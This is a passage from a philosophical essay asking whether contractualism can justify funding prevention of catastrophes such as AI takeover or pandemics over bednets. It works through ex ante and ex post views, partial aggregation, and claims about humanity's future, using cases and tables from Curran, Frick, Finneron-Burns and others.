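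Taxes that rise with income could solve this. If the poor person paid less than $280 and the rich person less than $5,600, both would gain. Sunstein explains that using the average value for everyone tends to help poor people when somebody else pays for their protection, and to hurt them when they must pay for it themselves.

When some people do lose, cost-benefit analysis has to weigh their losses against other people's gains, as the EPA acknowledges. A policy passes the test if the winners could compensate the losers, even if they don't. Without compensation, the government can no longer tell each person that the policy is in their interest. Partial aggregationists could still defend some such policies on different grounds if the gains and losses are similar in size.

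Contractualists have a further reason to distrust these dollar values. The package lowers a rich person's risk of death by as much as a poor person's, so their claims to it should be about equally strong. On Sunstein's figures, the rich person's claim counts for 20 times as much because rich people can spare more money. In *Valuing Life*, Sunstein accepts that agencies should generally use lower values for programmes that mainly benefit the poor, but thinks higher values may be appropriate when other people pay for the programme. US agencies generally avoid the problem by using one value for everybody.

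Willingness to pay can also understate a very strong claim. In another of Sunstein's examples, polluted water gives poor people a one-in-20 chance of dying each year. Protection would cost $2 per person, but they are willing to pay only $1. Sunstein thinks they may have a right to protection, and that the government should subsidise it rather than make them buy it.

### Governments and donors

A government that taxes its citizens to protect them can often say that they are getting something worth more than they paid. A philanthropist choosing between strangers can't say this, because the strangers pay nothing, and so has to explain why one group gets the money rather than another. There is also no reason to value a poor child's life by what her parents could pay, since nobody is asking them to pay.

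A good cost-benefit ratio also doesn't show that a donor should choose catastrophe prevention over bednets. Shulman and Thornley's package costs about $2.2 million per American life saved, which is cheap by the standards of US safety policy. Counting five billion deaths worldwide in a catastrophe, it costs about $80,000 per life saved, or $16,000 if it lowers the risk by 0.5 percentage points. GiveWell estimates that nets in Ituri save a life for $3,700. Even if the package removed the entire 1.85% risk, it would cost about $4,300 per life. Some parts of the package may be far more cost-effective than the whole, but a donor can't identify them from the overall ratio.

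A donor might do better by campaigning for governments to adopt the package. Shulman and Thornley point out that few people have a personal incentive to do this, because a campaigner bears much of the cost and gets only a tiny share of the benefit. If a $10 million campaign raised the chance of adoption by one percentage point, it would save 50,000 lives in expectation, at $200 of the donor's money per life. But, as with the campaign for AI laws, each person's claim to the campaign would be weak, about 1/1,500 as strong as a child's claim to a net in Ituri.

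## Whether the objection would also condemn public health and safety policy

Many ordinary policies, such as seat belt laws, clean air rules and flood defences, also lower each person's risk by only a small amount. Each person therefore has only a weak claim to them, but most people think governments should have them. If contractualism puts bednets ahead of preventing catastrophes because prevention benefits each person so little, it may have to put bednets ahead of these policies too. Anyone who finds that absurd has a reason to doubt contractualism.

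### A volcano and one patient

Curran raises the problem with a case called Natural Disaster. A volcano above a city of ten million people has a 0.05% chance of erupting and killing them all, and an expensive engineering project would remove the danger. In a faraway city, Donald will die of an illness unless he gets an expensive treatment. There is only enough money for either the project or the treatment.

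The project would save 5,000 lives in expectation (0.05% of ten million). Contractualism still favours Donald, whichever way it measures claims:

- On the ex ante view, the project cuts each resident's risk of death by one in 2,000. The treatment saves Donald from certain death, so his claim is about 2,000 times as strong.
- On the ex post view, the risk is correlated, as in Catastrophic Risk, so we must discount each resident's claim against death by 99.95%. That again leaves one 2,000th of a full claim.

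Curran admits this is hard to accept. Governments seem to have a duty to deal with such dangers, even if that leaves less money for people who are already seriously ill.

At $10 million per statistical life, the project is worth $5,000 to each resident. If the residents each paid less than that for it themselves, it could be in everyone's interest, like Shulman and Thornley's package. The conflict with Donald arises only if the money would otherwise have gone to patients like him.

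Partial aggregationists may not have to choose Donald either. By the cycling figure used earlier, a one-in-2,000 risk of death equals the risk of cycling 17,500 miles, and it is doubtful that Donald could demand that a stranger take that risk. If he could not, Curran's sacrifice test does not exclude the residents' claims, which together are worth 5,000 lives in expectation. If the eruption were 1,000 times less likely, the project would still save five lives in expectation. But it would reduce each resident's risk by only one in two million, as in Arthur's case, so the test would exclude their claims.

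### Rose's prevention paradox

Public health depends heavily on small reductions in many people's risk. The British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose observed that the many people at low or moderate risk of a disease often account for more deaths than the few at high risk. Lowering everyone's risk slightly can therefore save more lives than concentrating on the people in most danger. Rose called it a paradox that a measure can greatly benefit a population while offering little to each person in it.

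Statins, which lower cholesterol, are an example. *From Risk Markers to Preventive Action*, a review of ways to prevent heart disease and related conditions, reports their effect on people with a five-year risk below 10%. For each 1 mmol/L cut in LDL cholesterol, there were about 11 fewer major vascular events, such as heart attacks and strokes, per 1,000 people treated over five years, so about 989 of them got no such benefit.

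Some measures do far less for each person. Kelleher (2013), in *Prevention, Rescue, and Tiny Risks*, imagines a disease that gives each of 300 million people a two-in-ten-million chance of dying. Halving that risk would prevent 30 deaths, but it would reduce each person's risk by only as much as an average car trip adds.

| Measure | People helped | Cut in each person's risk | Expected benefit | Chance of helping anyone |
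|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statins for five years | 1 million | 1 in 91 (vascular event) | 11,000 events prevented | Almost 100% |
| Kelleher's example | 300 million | 1 in 10 million (death) | 30 lives saved | Almost 100% |
| Natural Disaster | 10 million | 1 in 2,000 (death) | 5,000 lives saved | 0.05% |

The ex post view does not condemn the first two measures if people's risks are independent, because the measures will almost certainly spare somebody a serious harm. The ex ante view without aggregation puts saving one dying patient ahead of all three measures. The sacrifice test gives mixed results. Someone may surely refuse to take on a one-in-91 chance of a heart attack or stroke, even to save a stranger, so the test does not exclude claims to statins. But nobody may refuse to make a car trip to save a life, so the test excludes the claims in Kelleher's example, and 30 people die as a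 result.

### Should the people at greatest risk come first?

Stephen John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, traces the paradox to a conflict between two plausible principles, that we should save the greater number and that we should save those most at risk. Ex ante contractualism explains why the second is attractive. John thinks it fits our intuitions in many of these cases, though perhaps not all, so he treats it as a source of important considerations rather than a complete ethics of risk.

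In *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine*, John describes an epidemiologist who gave a talk praising Rose's insight, then complained that a friend had been fined for driving just over 80 on the motorway and asked why the police didn't go after boy racers instead. The talk had already answered that question, since many slightly dangerous drivers can do more harm than a few very dangerous ones. John suggests that such reactions may reflect a real conflict between moral reasons, not just a failure to understand the mathematics.

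If John is right, a contractualist can approve the volcano project by giving some weight to the number of lives at stake, as Frick does. But the same reasons would also count in favour of AI research.

Kelleher goes further and argues that prevention is no less important when each person gains only a little. He examines an argument from the medical ethicist Tony Hope, in which a miner is trapped and the rescue is safer for each rescuer when more people join. Each rescuer has a one-in-1,000 risk of death in a party of 100 and a one-in-10,000 risk in a party of 100,000. Any rescuer would rather belong to the larger party, but about ten of its members will die to save one miner. Hope thinks that choosing the larger party is a mistake, and that a health service makes the same mistake if it pays for kidney dialysis when statins would do more good for the money.

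Kelleher replies that rescuers take on a new risk, while people who go without statins keep a risk they already had. The distinction is fair, but it also applies to Curran's sacrifice test. Harry takes on a new risk when he crosses the road, and Curran uses his case to judge the claims of people who want relief from an existing risk.

Kelleher's own example involves two automated firing squads. One will shoot the only person in front of it, and the other will shoot one of 1,000 people, chosen at random. You can stop only one. Kelleher sees no reason to prefer stopping the first, even though the person facing it has a claim 1,000 times as strong as anyone else's. Kelleher concludes that comparing one person's claim with another's is the wrong method for such cases, though it may be right for weighing headaches against deaths. The argument is persuasive for most public health policy, where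 some people will almost certainly die without the measure. It less clearly applies to the volcano, which will probably kill nobody.

### Climate change and broken glass

A reader commenting on the Rethink Priorities essay asks what contractualism recommends about climate change and great-power war, since one person's efforts make little difference to either. Fischer replies that people may work on these problems but plausibly don't owe it to anyone to do so when they could instead help starving children or people with serious preventable diseases.

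The reader finds this bizarre because, if everyone accepted it, nobody would be left to work on climate change. The scientists would take well-paid jobs and give their earnings to AMF. Another commenter points out that AMF can use only so much money. If even 10% of the richest 10% of people gave it a significant amount, everyone who needed a bed net could have one. But the commenter thinks people in a contractualist world would still spend almost unlimited sums on single identifiable victims before turning to large-scale problems.

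Contractualists could say that emitting carbon harms people, and that causing harm is harder to justify than failing to prevent it. This might show that people have a duty to cut their own emissions, but it would not explain why a government should pay for flood defences.

The same reader raises an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A camper leaves broken glass in the woods, and 20 years later a child steps on it and cuts a foot badly. Suppose a million people might have walked there, each with a minute chance of injury. Each would have a claim to one millionth of the benefit of avoiding a cut foot, which is probably weaker than the camper's claim not to spend five minutes burying the glass. On the ex ante view, it therefore seems permissible for the camper to leave it there.

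Fischer answers that contractualists can still call the camper callous or indecent. But they can't say that the child's claim would win if burying the glass meant neglecting someone with a much more serious need. Campers rarely face that choice, so Fischer thinks contractualists can condemn the camper in any realistic case.

This answer explains what is wrong with the camper's character, but not why the child had a claim to protection. Scanlon's theory offers a better answer because it is a test of general principles. If every camper may leave glass behind, each walker faces the danger from all of them, and a rule requiring campers to bury it could be in everyone's interest. Many safety regulations have the same justification. This justification works less well for Natural Disaster, where the project does nothing for Donald.

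### Disasters that are rare and protection that works

Besides a defence that judges whole programmes of disaster protection together, Curran offers one that applies to single projects:

1. Many forms of disaster protection are known to work. Earthquake-resistant buildings reliably save lives when there is an earthquake, and evacuation plans do so when a volcano erupts.
2. If such a project probably won't save anyone soon, that is because disasters are rare.
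3. A disaster is more likely to happen at some point in a long period than in a short one.
4. So over a long enough period we can expect the project to save lives, and on the ex post view the claims in its favour become strong.
5. Efforts to shape the far future are different, because we don't know whether they will work. A catastrophe may even be likely, but considering a longer period makes us no more confident of preventing it.

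Curran notes that this lets contractualists support some long-term projects, as long as they reliably meet a need that is very likely to arise.

Curran does not give a period for the volcano's 0.05% risk. If it is a yearly risk, the chance of an eruption is about 5% over a century, 39% over 1,000 years and 92% over 5,000 years. The city would have to maintain the project for millennia before an eruption became likely, and almost everyone it saved would be born long after Donald's death. The defence works better for earthquakes. If a severe one strikes every 100 years on average, a building that stands for 50 years has about a 40% chance of going through one. But a claim against death discounted to 40% of its strength is weaker than Donald's claim, so a contractualist who compares claims one by one would still treat him.

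Without a limit on the period, the defence would also cover very remote dangers. At the rate Greaves and MacAskill assume for large asteroid strikes, the average wait for one would be 15 billion years, longer than the universe has existed.

Curran uses the defence only for the ex post view, but considering a longer period can help on the ex ante view too. With a 0.05% annual risk of dying in an eruption, a resident with 40 years left to live has about a 2% chance of dying that way. A project that lasted 40 years would reduce the resident's risk of death more than twice as much as a net does for a child in Ituri.

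### Is AI safety more like earthquake-resistant building or an unproven technique?

On current evidence, most AI safety work is closer to an unproven technique. Nobody has seen a safety method prevent an AI takeover, whereas engineers know how their buildings have performed in real earthquakes. If a safety method doesn't work, relying on it for longer won't help. In the comments on the Rethink Priorities essay, Fischer is pessimistic about our ability to reduce AI risk and mentions the worry that attempts to reduce existential risk might sometimes increase it.

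Preparing for pandemics is more like preparing for earthquakes, because severe pandemics recur and vaccines are a tested protection. Curran's defence therefore supports some work on catastrophes but excludes much work on AI.

It is harder to explain why the source of the uncertainty should matter to the people at risk. Suppose the volcano project is certain to eliminate a 0.05% risk of death, while an AI project has a 0.5% chance of preventing a catastrophe whose probability is 10%. Both reduce each person's risk of death by 0.05 percentage points, so on the ex ante view people have equally strong claims to either project.

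A preference for proven methods would also count against the research that produces them. Earthquake-resistant design was once unproven, and a contractualist government might have treated someone like Donald instead of supporting early work on it.

One commenter on the essay has a similar worry about looking for better ways to help people. Suppose you are sure to help A, but are considering research that might lead you to help B or C instead, with each of the three equally likely to get your help. A would lose a 67% chance of help, while B and C would each gain only 33%. On the ex ante view, A's claim is the strongest, so you should not do the research. But if you first consider only B, A loses 50% and B gains 50%, so you may go ahead. If you then add C, A and B each lose 17% and C gains 33%, so you may go ahead again. The research therefore seems to be permissible if you consider B and C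 one after the other, but not if you consider them together.

### A reason to reject contractualism?

Curran claims to have answered the objection only "to some extent". Some natural disasters are hard to protect people against, and the ex ante view still rules out most efforts to help people in the far future. Curran recognises that this alone may be unacceptable.

Curran grants in the 2025 article that critics of anti-aggregative views can take such verdicts as further evidence that these views give too little weight to how much is at stake and are unworkable in practice. Longtermism would then only provide a useful counterexample in a dispute about aggregation.

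This criticism is strongest against the ex ante view without aggregation, which would put Donald ahead of a health measure that was almost certain to save dozens of people. Partial aggregationists can reply that a one-in-2,000 cut in risk is large enough to count against Donald's claim. But the campaign for AI laws described earlier would cut everyone's risk by the same amount, so on the ex ante view their claims would count against his too.

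## One donor's contribution or the whole field's effort

These verdicts depend on how much spending we assess at once. Curran asks what Arthur should do with a single donation, and the Rethink Priorities essay compares one "substantial donation" with another. If a thousand donors decided together, the answer might be the opposite.

### The same money, assessed two ways

Suppose that organisations working on AI risk spend $1 billion, and that this lowers everyone's risk of dying in an AI catastrophe by one percentage point. One donor supplies $1 million of it and achieves a thousandth of the effect. The alternative is to buy mosquito nets, which, on GiveWell's figures for Ituri, cost $32 for each additional child protected and lower that child's risk of death by 1 in 120.

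| | AI work, $1 billion | AI work, $1 million | Nets, $1 billion | Nets, $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People helped | 8 billion | 8 billion | 31 million | 31,000 |
| Cut in each person's risk | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 120 | 1 in 120 |
| Lives saved in expectation | 80 million | 80,000 | 260,000 | 260 |
| Chance of saving anyone | 1% | 0.001% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

A child's claim to a net is about 830 times as strong as anyone's claim to the single donor's AI gift, but each person's claim to the whole field's work is 1.2 times as strong as the child's. On the ex ante view without aggregation, the single donor should therefore buy nets, while the thousand donors together should fund the field. Partial aggregation leads to the same two conclusions if a claim counts only when it is at least a tenth as strong as its strongest competitor. Full aggregation favours AI work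 in both cases.

A smaller gift of nets reaches fewer children but still gives each of them a whole net, whereas a smaller gift to AI work does less for each of the same eight billion people. The contrast is weaker if donors cannot choose which of the 300,000 children in the Ituri campaign they help. The strength of each child's claim to the $1 million is then only about 1 in 1,150, though that is still 87 times the strength of a person's claim to the AI gift.

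The essay suggests that contractualists should maximise something like the relevant claims they satisfy per dollar, weighted by strength. This leaves open how much spending to assess at once. A dollar of AI work satisfies the same total of claims whether we assess it alone or as part of a billion dollars of spending, but under partial aggregation those claims are relevant only if we assess the whole billion.

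The assumption that $1 billion would cut the risk by one percentage point is also generous. Greaves and MacAskill assume that sum would cut it by one in 100,000, which is what the single donor achieves here. On their figure, anyone who refuses to add up claims should put bednets ahead of the whole field's effort, as well as the single donor's.

### A thousand justified gifts

Suppose each of the thousand donors follows the ex ante view separately and buys nets. Together they protect 31 million children, and the AI field gets nothing. A child who gets a net has her risk of death cut by 0.83 percentage points. If all the donors had funded the field instead, everyone alive would have had their risk cut by one point. The donors' separate choices therefore leave everyone with worse prospects, even the children who get nets.

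The child might still be better off with the net if the catastrophe is decades away, but almost eight billion other people would be worse off.

This is a serious problem for the ex ante view, whose main attraction was that it favored what was in everyone's interest, as in Frick's Vaccine 2. Steuwer objects to the ex post view because its verdict on treating California's groundwater can change depending on whether the state or the counties decide. The ex ante view avoids that problem because dividing California into counties does not change any resident's risk, but its verdict does change when donors divide up an effort that protects everyone.

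### Lottery and Grand Lottery

Curran also considers assessing many projects together, but as a way for the ex post view to justify protection against natural disasters. The argument starts with a case called Lottery, in which you can either save one life or take a ticket in a lottery with N tickets. If your ticket wins, you save 100,000 people who would otherwise die.

Suppose that one of 1,000 tickets will save 100,000 people. Yours saves 100 lives in expectation, but has a 99.9% chance of saving nobody. The ex post view discounts each of the 100,000 claims by 99.9%, so on that view you should save the one person instead.

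In Grand Lottery, you can either save X lives or take one ticket in each of X separate lotteries. With 1,000 tickets in each, your chance of winning at least once rises as follows:

| Lotteries entered | Chance of at least one win |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |

With 5,000 lotteries, you can be almost certain of saving at least 100,000 people. Their claims need hardly any discount, so the 5,000 people you could save instead no longer have clearly stronger claims. Curran thinks a programme of disaster protection can work the same way. A single flood barrier may never save anyone, but a country that builds barriers in many places can expect some of them to save lives.

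The ex post view can therefore justify a programme even if it cannot justify any of the programme's individual projects. Curran notes that philosophers usually count this as a weakness of the view, but here it helps justify the programme.

On the ex ante view, entering many separate lotteries doesn't strengthen anyone's claim, because each lottery is for different people, just as barriers in different towns protect different residents. Each person still has a 1-in-1,000 chance of rescue, however many other lotteries you enter. Curran mentions another version in which you take many tickets in the same lottery, like a town that adopts several measures against the same flood. Each extra ticket then improves the same people's prospects, so their claims get stronger on the ex ante view too. AI safety is more like this version, since every project protects the same eight billion people.

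### Programmes that may fail and projects that add nothing

The defence works only if a programme is almost certain to save lives. Curran gives the example of a disaster programme with a 70% chance of doing so. The programme seems well worth having, but the claims in its favour lose 30% of their strength, and a patient who will certainly die without treatment has a stronger claim.

Curran suggests that contractualists could either accept this limit, since the defence still covers the programmes that it would be most absurd to forbid, or adopt partial aggregation. A claim 70% as strong as a claim against certain death is surely relevant, and two such claims outweigh one claim against certain death. Partial aggregation is the better response, because few real programmes are almost certain to succeed.

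Judging a programme as a whole can also make useless projects within it seem justified. Suppose a disaster programme will almost certainly save 500 people, and a city adds a warning siren that nobody can hear. The siren costs as much as the treatment that would save Donald, the patient competing with the volcano project in Natural Disaster. The enlarged programme still seems justified, because it will almost certainly save 500 people whose claims are each about as strong as Donald's. Yet the siren does nothing, and Donald dies without the treatment.

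Curran recognises this problem and sets two conditions for it to arise, both of which the siren meets. The extra project must not endanger so many people that we no longer expect the programme to save lives. It must also not take resources that could satisfy at least as many equally strong claims as the programme does.

One solution is to compare the programme with and without each part. Without the siren, the same 500 people live and so does Donald, so the city should not buy it. This comparison can also rule out a flood barrier with a one-in-1,000 chance of saving a town, because Donald's claim is about 1,000 times as strong as any resident's claim to that barrier. If every other barrier also competed with a patient like Donald, a government using this comparison would cancel them all, one by one.

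A government could instead keep every part that saves more lives in expectation than the money would save elsewhere. This rule would exclude the siren and keep the good barriers, but it relies on the kind of aggregation contractualists wanted to avoid.

The problem is worse for AI safety, because it is much harder to tell which projects are useless. Even if the field as a whole cuts the risk by one percentage point, a few projects may account for nearly all of that reduction. A donor to any of the others could still cite the field's success.

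### Does the defence cover AI safety?

Curran doubts that the programme defence can justify work on catastrophic risk. Each project makes so little difference that a programme would need an impractical number of them to be almost certain of saving lives. If donations like Arthur's each had an independent one-in-two-million chance of success, a 99% chance would take more than nine million of them. Curran adds that the projects' chances are partly, though not fully, linked because many rely on similar assumptions and models.

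This reason is much weaker if the AI safety field as a whole has a sizeable effect. In the example above, a thousand donors are enough to cut everyone's risk by one percentage point.

But there is a better reason to deny AI work this defence. Work to prevent a catastrophe saves people only if the catastrophe would otherwise have happened. If the risk is 10%, even a field that removed all of it would have a 90% chance of saving nobody. In Arthur's case the baseline risk is one in a million, so no number of donations could give more than a one-in-a-million chance of saving anyone. Adding other catastrophes to the programme raises this limit only a little. A programme against AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war together would have at most a 17% chance of preventing a catastrophe this century, on the estimates that Shulman and Thornley use.

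On the ex post view without aggregation, then, nets take priority over both the whole AI field's work and the single donor's gift. With partial aggregation, the answer depends on the test of relevance. Each person's claim to the field's work is a hundredth as strong as a claim against certain death, so it fails the made-up threshold of one tenth. But it passes Curran's sacrifice test if nobody is required to accept a 1-in-100 risk of death to save a stranger. The claims would then add up to 80 million lives, against 260,000 for nets. The single donor's gift probably fails Curran's test, since a 1-in-100,000 risk of death is about the risk of cycling 350 miles.

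### Principles for everyone or one act at a time

Scanlon's theory seems to favour assessing the whole field, because it tests general principles rather than single acts. The Rethink Priorities essay compares people's claims directly instead of testing principles, and says this does not damage the relevant parts of the theory, but the difference matters in this case. Consider the principle that every donor should satisfy the strongest individual claim that their own gift could satisfy. If all thousand donors follow it, everyone has worse prospects than if the donors had all funded the AI field, so everyone has a reason to reject the principle.

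People might prefer a principle asking donors to support joint efforts that would do a lot for each person. This would not require every donor to fund AI work, since the second billion dollars would probably achieve less than the first, and some donors could buy nets instead.

Murphy, in *Nonlegislative Justification*, argues that moral theorists should not reason as if they were making laws. Legislators can expect most people to comply, partly because the state enforces the law, but moral theorists have no reason to assume any particular level of compliance. This matters because if only 100 of the thousand donors funded AI work, they might cut everyone's risk by only 1 in 1,000, and a child's claim to a net would be over eight times as strong. Some joint efforts may also achieve nothing unless enough people contribute.

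So a donor should consider what other people will do. But even if the other 999 are certain to give, this donor's $1 million changes each person's risk by only 1 in 100,000. The donor must still decide whether to assess that gift alone or as part of the group's effort.

Hare (2016), in *Should We Wish Well to All?*, builds up from dealings with individuals:

1. When you are dealing with one person, you may do what is best for that person in expectation.
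2. Dealing with a group may consist of many dealings with individuals.
3. So you may do what is best in expectation for everyone in the group.

Hare argues against theories, including standard ex post forms of egalitarianism, under which people sometimes should not do what is best for everybody in expectation. The argument fits mass vaccination well, because vaccinating one child leaves the others no worse off. But each donor's gift of nets leaves eight billion people at slightly greater risk than a gift to AI work would. So a thousand such gifts may not be justified together even if each is justified alone. Hare's conclusion supports funding the AI field if that would give everyone, including the children who need nets, better prospects.

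### Frick's decomposition test

Frick requires each step in a plan to be justifiable to everyone when it is taken. Steuwer explains this requirement, called the Decomposition Test, with the example of medical experiments. A policy of experimenting on randomly chosen people might improve everyone's prospects before the draw. But it fails the test because once the researchers know who has been chosen, they cannot justify the harm to those people.

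Steuwer also applies the test to a story about an Allied air base in the Second World War, which Anatol Rapoport told but could not vouch for. In the story, pilots had a one-in-four chance of surviving their missions. Under another plan, half the pilots, chosen by lot, would have flown with more bombs but too little fuel to return, while the other half stayed behind. Before the draw, each pilot would have had a one-in-two chance of surviving, but the base rejected the plan. The test supports that decision because the commanders would have been sending the chosen pilots to certain death.

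The test also makes the ex ante view less attractive because it forbids a plan that improves everyone's prospects, and improving everyone's prospects was Frick's main reason for choosing Vaccine 2. It also threatens Curran's programme defence. If the government must justify each flood barrier separately, it can't answer Donald by pointing to all the other barriers. The same goes for each grant from a large AI safety budget.

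### Learning who the victims are

Frick needs something like this test because ex ante verdicts can change when people learn who the victims will be. Rüger illustrates this with a variation on Vaccine 3, which does nothing for 1,000 children with a particular gene. In the variation, doctors have tested all the children, but a computer failure has destroyed the record of who has the gene. For all anyone knows, each child has a 99.9% chance of survival, the same as with Vaccine 2. On the ex ante view, doctors may therefore use the vaccine, but not if someone recovers the names.

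Everyone knew from the start that 1,000 children had the gene, and that learning their names would change the verdict whoever they were. Rüger thinks the names should make no difference. Suikkanen likewise objects that ex ante views treat irrelevant information about identity as morally significant.

Frick discusses a similar case in which a test could identify the children but would be very expensive. Doctors could tell each child that the vaccine was very likely to help them, given how much it was reasonable to spend on finding out more. This is a good reason not to pay for the test, but it doesn't explain why the children's names would matter if someone found them out for free.

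The AI field's narrow lead over nets depends on the same kind of ignorance. If donors knew which children the nets would save, about 260,000 children would each have a claim to be saved from near-certain death, about 100 times as strong as anyone's claim to the field's work. Donors already know that there are likely to be such children, even if they don't know who they are. Someone who agrees with Rüger and refuses to add up claims should therefore put nets ahead of the whole field. Steuwer would give full claims only to children whose fate is already settled, for example by a weakness in their immune system. If chance will decide which children the mosquitoes infect, it is not yet settled which children the nets would save.

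## Whether contractualism can count the loss of humanity's future

The children whom bed nets save already exist, but most of the people who would benefit from humanity's survival will never exist if humanity dies out.

One catastrophe might kill everybody, while another kills everybody except 10,000 people, whose descendants slowly rebuild civilisation. The death tolls are almost the same, but on Greaves and MacAskill's smallest estimate extinction also prevents 10¹⁴ future lives, so anyone who adds up benefits will think it vastly worse. Many people feel that extinction would be a special tragedy, but Mogensen observes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that there is less agreement about why. A contractualist can count the difference between the two catastrophes only if it gives somebody a claim.

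### Deaths, suffering and despair

The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns has asked what Scanlon's theory implies about extinction. *What's wrong with human extinction?* (Finneron-Burns 2017) considers four reasons for thinking it wrong:

- It would prevent a great many people from being born.
- It would end rational life and civilisation.
- It would cause existing people pain or early death.
- It would traumatise existing people, who might despair at having no descendants or see their projects lose their point.

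Finneron-Burns accepts only the pain, the deaths and the trauma as reasons against extinction. The loss of civilisation, or of the happiness that future lives would contain, is an impersonal reason, so contractualism's restriction to personal reasons excludes it.

An earlier thesis, *What We Owe to Future People* (Finneron-Burns 2015), argues that if a principle allowed someone to end humanity by killing or forcibly sterilising people, the victims could reasonably reject it. But if extinction came about without anything objectionable happening to anyone, the thesis holds that nobody could reasonably reject a principle that permitted it. According to Finneron-Burns, this puts people who do or will exist ahead of people who merely could, but does not put present people ahead of future ones.

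On this account, a catastrophe that kills eight billion people is a terrible wrong if someone causes it, but it is hardly any worse if it ends humanity. Compared with a catastrophe that leaves 10,000 survivors, extinction adds 10,000 deaths, and the strongest claim is against death in both cases. The survivors might even suffer more than anyone who died quickly. So each living person's claim to protection from extinction is roughly the claim that earlier sections compared with a child's claim to a bed net.

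### People who would never exist

The obvious way to count more is to give claims to the people whom extinction would prevent. Finneron-Burns has three arguments against this, which Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) examine in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*:

1. We wrong people by ignoring their interests. If we follow a principle that lets us not create someone, that person never exists to bear any burden, so we have ignored nobody's interests.
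2. Existence is not itself an interest. It is what a person needs in order to have interests at all.
3. If merely possible people could object strongly enough to not being created, almost everything we do would be wrong, since we are always failing to create somebody.

Beard and Kaczmarek reply with an idea from Derek Parfit's last paper. Existing may not be better for a person than never existing, because never existing is not a condition that anyone is in, but it can still be good for them. A person with a happy life would be glad to have it. When we choose not to create that person, we withhold a benefit, though we impose no burden. Beard and Kaczmarek also point out that we would surely wrong a child by creating it for a life of constant suffering. The child has an interest in the kind of life it would lead, so the claim that existence itself is not an interest proves little.

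The example of the suffering child is less helpful than it looks. If we create the child, it suffers and can complain, but if we don't create a happy child, no one exists to complain. Many people think this difference explains why it is wrong to have a child who will be miserable but not wrong to remain childless. Beard and Kaczmarek would say that demanding an actual victim begs the question, and they may be right, but they accept that a contractualist can legitimately refuse to grant claims to possible people.

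Their answer to the third argument matters more for a donor. They suggest that existing people's claims to be made better off could take priority over possible people's claims to be created, even when creation is the larger benefit. This would avoid the implication that ordinary life is full of wrongs against the unborn. But if even smaller benefits for the living take priority over claims to be created, those claims cannot outweigh a child's claim not to die of malaria. Claims to be created would also be tiny if we assessed them one possible person at a time, as Fischer and his co-author do.

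Beard and Kaczmarek have also argued that extinction would wrong people who are already dead. According to the preface of *Studies on Climate Ethics and Future Generations* (Campbell and Torpman 2023), they think many people in the past made sacrifices for later generations, and that we wrong them if we squander those sacrifices. This argument has the advantage of giving actual people a claim. But it is hard to see how such a claim could compete with a claim against death, since nothing we do now can make a dead person's life go worse in the way that malaria does a child's.

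### Projects that need a future

Living people may have a stake in the future beyond their own survival. In *Death and the Afterlife*, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler imagines learning that you will live a normal lifespan but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth 30 days after your death. In another case, which he takes from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, humanity has become infertile and the last generation is growing old. Neither case shortens your own life, but Scheffler expects that many people would lose much of their motivation and their confidence that what they do is worthwhile.

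Some projects depend on later generations. It may seem pointless to look for a cure for cancer if the search will probably take longer than humanity has left, or if nobody will be around to benefit. Finneron-Burns adds politics, art and philosophy to these projects. She finds it plausible that most people would become less motivated, but not that they would lose all pleasure in life. Some people would not care, but that doesn't matter much for contractualism, because a principle can be open to rejection even if only some of those it affects have good reason to object.

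Scheffler goes further and argues that the existence of future strangers matters more to us, in some ways, than our own survival. People live fairly contentedly knowing that they will die, but would despair if they learned that no more children would be born. Their despair does not show what they would give up for future generations. Someone might be miserable in an infertile world and still refuse to die 40 years early to prevent it.

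These claims are strongest in the infertile world. Suppose you could either restore everyone's fertility or save one person's life. If claims can't be added up, saving the life takes priority, unless someone's despair would be as bad as death. Partial aggregation could easily give the opposite answer. On the made-up scale where death is 100 and paraplegia is 40, three people whose despair was as bad as paraplegia would be enough to outweigh the death.

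Most of the catastrophes that worry donors would kill people instead. A sudden one would leave little time for despair, though one could hold that a project's failure is bad for the person who cared about it even if she never finds out. Suppose, generously, that the loss of humanity's future is as bad for each person as their own death. Everyone's claim to protection then doubles:

| Cut in everyone's risk | Claim from own death | Claim with the future included | Child's claim to a net |
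|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 percentage points | 0.5 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 1 percentage point | 1 | 2 | 0.83 |

For a single donor's gift, the change makes almost no difference, because a child's claim to a net is still over 400 times as strong as the competing claim. It can reverse the conclusion only when the two claims are already close in strength. A net also protects more than the child's own interests, since her death can destroy what matters most in her parents' lives.

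### Humanity as something valuable in itself

Frick's defence of the ex ante view gave contractualists their main argument against catastrophe prevention, but he also thinks that we have moral reasons to keep humanity going. In *On the survival of humanity* (2017), he rejects the view that these reasons come from the happiness of additional people. One of his arguments borrows an example from the philosopher John Broome. When a government makes roads safer, the people it saves will have descendants, whose total wellbeing will probably far exceed that of the people saved, but nobody counts those descendants when deciding whether to build a crash barrier.

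Beard and Kaczmarek suggest instead that we don't count those descendants because we know too little about them. They point out that people also ignore the chance that some descendants will have terrible lives, although hardly anyone thinks creating such lives is morally neutral.

Frick proposes instead that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake and not just for what it does for anyone. He bases this on distinctive human capacities, such as complex language, sensitivity to moral reasons, and the ability to make art and understand science. The right response to something with final value is often to cherish and protect it, which need not mean making more of it. In an example from Finneron-Burns's *‘Humanity’*, someone who values the Great Sphinx wants it to last but does not want a second one.

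Finneron-Burns objects that humanity is more like a forest than the Sphinx. Trees die, so people must keep planting new ones to preserve a forest. Frick's view therefore does require creating some new people, and it is unclear how many. If a catastrophe left only one man and one woman alive, the species would still exist, but most people who worry about extinction would not feel reassured. Nor would they if a virus left billions of people alive but destroyed their ability to reason. They seem to want to preserve human achievement and flourishing more than the species itself.

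Frick agrees that the value of humanity gives us reason to make sure that humanity flourishes, not just that it "grimly soldiers on". Owen Clifton makes a compatible point in a paper on extinction, which Queen's University summarises. A vast dystopia could contain more total happiness than a smaller utopia, yet only losing the utopia seems terrible.

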